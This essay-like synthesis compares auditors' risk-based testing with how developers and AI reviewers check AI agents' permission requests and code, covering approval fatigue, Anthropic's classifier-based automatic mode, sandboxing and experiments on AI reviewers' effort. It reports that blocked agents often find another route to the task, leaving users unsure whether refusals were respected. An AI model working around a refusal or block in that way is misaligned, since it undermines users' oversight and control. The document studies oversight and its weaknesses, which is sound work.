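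The two jobs differ most in inspection. Auditors do extra work where they expect inspectors to look. Most developers have no outside inspector, and four in five of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues didn't log or audit agents' actions, so there may be little for an inspector to read. Some projects do set rules. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, 74% of which required human involvement. Such a rule sets a minimum level of involvement, but a developer could meet it just by clicking "approve."

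Auditors decide most of a client's testing in one planning process each year, while a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day. This repetition probably explains much of the decline during Anthropic's experiment, since the commands were no less dangerous later in the session.

### Uniform approval

Approving every permission request seems to be a much more common failure than fully checking every one. Saved permissions, time pressure, unclear requests and repetition all encourage people to approve requests, and in the experiment, little scrutiny remained after 50 requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of developers refused blanket permission and asked to see every request, but they may not check each one they see.

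The evidence is less clear for code. Slightly more than half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they carefully reviewed most or all of what agents wrote, which would be close to checking everything fully regardless of risk. That is hard to reconcile with the 69% who said line-by-line review couldn't keep up, unless many of them review carefully without reading each line or overstate their care. In public projects, whether anyone comments on a pull request depends heavily on the project, but nobody knows whether riskier changes within a project get more attention.

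An auditor who ignores risk is likely to test safe accounts too much and risky ones somewhat too little, while a developer who approves every change doesn't check even the risky ones. Advice to spend less effort on low-risk work would help the auditor, but it would help the developer only if the saved time went into checking risky changes.

### Sending only the risky work to people

Software could sort agents' work by risk and send only the risky part to people. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human reviewers end up approving agent-written code without really checking it, because the code looks plausible, the tests pass and careful review takes too much effort. Monperrus would have other agents review most changes, with people stepping in when an agent was uncertain or a change crossed a set risk threshold. Monperrus bases the argument on earlier research and doesn't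 test the proposal.

In a made-up example, a developer has 600 minutes a week to review 60 agent-written changes. Twelve have a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and the other 48 have a 2% chance. The chance of missing an error after *m* minutes of review is e^(−m/15), so spending ten minutes on each change catches about half the errors. In the last column, the risk ratings are worthless and every change has the same 5.6% chance of error.

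| How the developer spends the time | Expected misses, ratings right | Expected misses, ratings worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| 10 minutes on every change | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 37.6 minutes on each high-rated change, 3.1 on each of the others | 0.98 | 2.24 |
| 50 minutes on each high-rated change, none on the others | 1.05 | 2.71 |

Reviewing only the 12 risky changes is nearly as good as the best possible split if the ratings are right, but it misses over 50% more errors than equal review if they are worthless. Even then, it is better than approving everything unread, so routing can improve on that habit without very good ratings, provided developers spend the saved time on the changes they still review.

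Anthropic's automatic mode applies a similar idea to permission requests. An AI classifier allows actions it judges safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment and didn't get worse during long sessions. Anthropic made the mode the default for many users in August 2026. A few months earlier, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) had described risk-based screening as the only approach that promised both little fatigue and high security. It said no product in use had adopted the approach.

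Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since automatic mode lets its agent work longer without interruption.

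But automatic mode doesn't send most risky work to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task, and the user takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on another way and couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals.

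Rules that users write themselves may not work well either. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking users about each action or having an AI model screen it automatically. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask," which returned the decision to them, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

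Another objection is that users can't easily correct a classifier they don't control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only a stream of permission requests or an AI reviewer that users have little or no say over. Monperrus also acknowledges that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. A routing system with such a blind spot would label a dangerous change as safe, so nobody would review it.

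Having a person check everything the classifier allows wouldn't solve this problem if that person behaved like the testers. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they had only a few requests to consider, but even early in a session the testers refused only about one dangerous command in six.

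A less tiring safeguard is to limit the damage an unchecked action can do. A sandbox restricts what an agent can reach, so software can approve routine actions inside it. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, and some useful work has to happen outside it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

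## An experiment with AI reviewers told how likely an error is

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) told AI reviewers how likely an error was before they decided how much to check. Reviewers in the studies of developers weren't told this, so Lijo's experiment is probably the most direct test so far of whether reviewers adjust how much they check to the risk they are told.

Each reviewer checked a one-page brief drafted by another AI model. The brief contained nine figures, giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies in the quarter ending June 30, 2026. The companies' filings were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the reviewer had to look the figures up. Each brief contained either no error or one that Lijo had planted, such as a figure from the wrong period or two swapped digits.

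The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's models. It could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%.

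The experiment consisted of 540 separate sessions, with no memory carried between them. In 120 of them, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, which was as low as 2%.

### All or nothing

Reviewers made more lookups when the stated error rate was higher, but in 96% of the 120 reviews they made either none or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, they made none in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, they made all nine in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, they made all nine in every review.

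This doesn't show in the averages, because reviewers told that an error was 5% likely averaged roughly five lookups, although hardly any made five. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that reviewers checked a little more with each increase in risk. A researcher who studied only rates of 10% and above would find uniform checking and might conclude that reviewers ignored risk.

The reviewer seems to have done the arithmetic in its instructions. At 2%, all 20 reviews that made one lookup or none wrote out the cost comparison. Lijo acknowledges that such a reviewer is following instructions, but points out that people set up real review systems this way.

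In another part of the experiment, the reviewer was not told how reliable the drafting model was. It checked every line of all 20 drafts and found nothing to correct.

### When one lookup is the best choice

Lijo also tested how well partial checks catch errors by giving reviewers a fixed number of lookups on drafts that all contained an error. Reviewers caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. With one lookup, they did better than chance, since checking a random line would have exposed the error about 15% of the time.

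These figures give the expected cost of each choice, in minutes per draft:

**Expected cost = 3 × lookups + 600 × error rate × share of errors missed**

| Error rate | No lookups | One lookup | Three lookups | Nine lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 27.0 |
| 2% | 12.0 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 27.0 |
| 4.5% | 27.0 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 43.8 | 40.2 | 27.0 |

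One lookup is better than none if 600 × 0.32 × the error rate is more than 3 minutes, which is true when the error rate is above about 1.6%. Going from one lookup to nine takes another 24 minutes and catches the remaining 68% of errors, so it is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 5.9%. Between those rates, one lookup is the best of the four choices.

Three lookups are never the best choice. Each lookup after the first catches only another 8 or 9% of the errors, so if a second is worth doing, so are all nine. Lijo didn't test other numbers of lookups.

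Lijo estimates that making one lookup would have saved less than a minute per draft at 2%, and about four minutes at 5%, compared with the better of the two extremes, making no lookups or all nine. This matches the table, where the differences are 0.8 and 3.6 minutes. But in some reviews the AI chose the worse extreme and lost more. Making no lookups at 5% is 6.6 minutes worse than making one, and making all nine at 2% is almost 16 minutes worse.

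The cutoffs are rough because the 32% comes from only 25 drafts, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 52%. One lookup would be best only for error rates between about 2.9% and 4.8% if the true figure is 17%, and between about 1.0% and 8.3% if it is 52%.

Checking all or nothing can be optimal even when partial checks are worth something, contrary to what Lijo says. If each of the nine lookups caught one-ninth of the errors, they would all be equally valuable, so it would be best to make all nine when the chance of an error was above 4.5% and none when it was below. A reviewer that treated every line as equally likely to contain the error would therefore have been right to check all or nothing. Its mistake would have been to underestimate how well it could guess which line to check. Increasing checks gradually as the risk rises makes sense when each check finds less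 than the one before, as in the earlier example of splitting audit hours.

### When the stated rate is wrong

Lijo also tested giving reviewers an error rate that was far too low. Of the 40 drafts, 12 contained an error (30%). Reviewers who were told the true rate corrected all 12. When Lijo told reviewers the rate was 3%, they made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 errors reached the client. Based on the times given in the instructions, these reviewers saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

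Lijo told some reviewers to treat claims about the drafting model's record as unverified, but this hardly helped, and they still missed seven of the 12 errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewers corrected the error in every review where they looked at a line exposing it. They missed errors because they checked too little.

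Here a single lookup would have been more valuable than Lijo's estimate of a few minutes suggests. It is the best choice at a stated rate of 3%, and if the true rate is 30%, it saves about 55 minutes per draft compared with no lookups. At that rate it would also find an error in about one draft in ten, instead of the roughly one in a hundred implied by a 3% rate, so anyone tracking the results would soon notice that the stated rate was wrong. Auditing standards similarly require some testing of every important account because a risk assessment can miss something.

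### What auditors have to work out for themselves

Auditors have to estimate risk from facts about the client, and nobody tells them what a missed misstatement would cost. They also have last year's file and many different accounts to test. Lijo's reviewers were told an error rate and the costs, did one kind of task, and had no earlier file. The experiment shows that checking can differ between drafts with different stated risks, much as an auditor's testing might differ between clients. It can't show whether checking changes when risk changes over time, because the reviewers had no old plan to repeat.

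Knowing the odds seems to matter a great deal to how a model tests. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a small AI model to read data files without telling it their formats. The model could test for the format before running its code, but each test or run reduced its score. They told it these penalties but not the odds of each format, and it always tested before its first run, even when a run reduced the score relatively little. Training on the task didn't change this. When they also gave it estimated odds, it adjusted its testing to the penalties, although its average score rose only slightly, from 0.229 to 0.240 without training.

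An AI reviewer that has to estimate risk itself may also rely on poor clues. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a small experiment on the forum LessWrong, AI reviewers chose whether to merge code or test it first. The code stayed the same and only the author's name changed. One reviewer, gpt-oss-120b, tended to test more when the code had any named author, even "an external assistant." Attributing the code to Google's Gemma models switched 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. The reviewers had reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on.

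To test for stickiness, researchers could give each reviewer a file showing how many lookups it made on the same drafting model's brief last quarter. Half the files would show nine lookups and half would show none, but every reviewer would receive the same current error rate, such as 2%. If reviewers with the nine-lookup file checked more, the old plan would be influencing them. The file should leave out what the earlier check found, because nine lookups that found no errors would be evidence that the drafting model was reliable.

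The researchers could then repeat the test at 30%, where copying an old plan of no lookups would do serious harm. They could also replace the stated rate with facts about the drafting model, so that the reviewer had to detect the change in risk. And they could give the reviewer several items with different risks in one session and too few lookups to check them all, which would be closer to planning an audit.

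There is some evidence that an old file would matter. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models grade texts with or without a low score from an earlier attempt in the prompt. Seven of the eight gave lower grades on average when the prompt included the old score. In a separate test, one model reconsidered 222 messages that another model had labeled incorrectly. It chose the correct label for 22% of them when it couldn't see the old label, and for 11% when it could.

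The auditors who kept last year's ratings on filled-in forms behaved similarly. But Kapetanovic and colleagues studied the models' verdicts, not how much the models checked, and the average effect for code review was close to zero. The prompts with old scores or labels also contained other details about the earlier attempt, which may explain part of the effect.

### Raising the effort setting

Many AI reviewers have an effort setting that users can raise to make the model do more before it answers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested whether raising it improves the reviewers' verdicts. Three Claude models each reviewed the same 90 agent-written patches (proposed code changes) to Django, a widely used web framework, at three effort levels. Nearly all the patches that Shen and colleagues classed as wrong had passed a benchmark's original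 tests but failed stricter ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort (of 55) | At medium effort | At high effort | Average cost per review at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 4.4, 9.5 and 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 2.3, 2.7 and 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 cents |

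The models caught more wrong patches at higher effort, but each still accepted at least 45% of them at every setting. Opus barely improved beyond medium effort, while Sonnet and Haiku each caught several more wrong patches at high effort than at medium. The improvement from low to high effort was statistically clear for Opus and Haiku and borderline for Sonnet. Opus and Sonnet rejected only two or three of the 35 correct patches at any setting, and Haiku rejected between two and seven.

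The stricter tests may make the reviewers look worse than they were. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the failed test checked. Without those patches, the benefit of high effort over low was no longer statistically significant by the study's standard for any of the models. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect. Clearer instructions about which defects matter might help more in those cases than extra effort.

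A user who raises the effort setting for every patch is asking for more checking regardless of risk, but the model can still vary its work within a setting. At low effort, Opus accepted 12 of the 35 correct patches (34%) and six of the 55 wrong ones (11%) without any recorded reasoning. This suggests that it could partly tell which patches needed more attention.

More effort doesn't help every model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the reference verdicts stayed at 84% when it did roughly four times as much reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 72% to 84% when its effort setting was raised from minimal to extra-high. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that a smaller model at higher effort often gave better judgments than a larger model at lower effort, and cost less. The code reviews are consistent with this.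 Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches, while Opus at low effort caught 18 and cost more than five times as much.

Ideally, the reviewer would save its effort for the riskier changes. But according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), models can't yet pick the right effort level from a description of the task, so the user or some other software would have to set it.

That may not be worth it when checking is so cheap. Moving Opus from low to medium effort costs about 5 cents more per review and catches another 20% of the wrong patches. If a wrong patch that gets through costs $100 to fix, the extra effort pays for itself when more than about one patch in 400 is wrong. Lijo's 3 minutes per lookup was also invented, and the actual sessions cost less than two cents each on average. At prices like these, checking everything fully could often be the right policy for an AI reviewer,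 provided it doesn't raise many false alarms for people to investigate.
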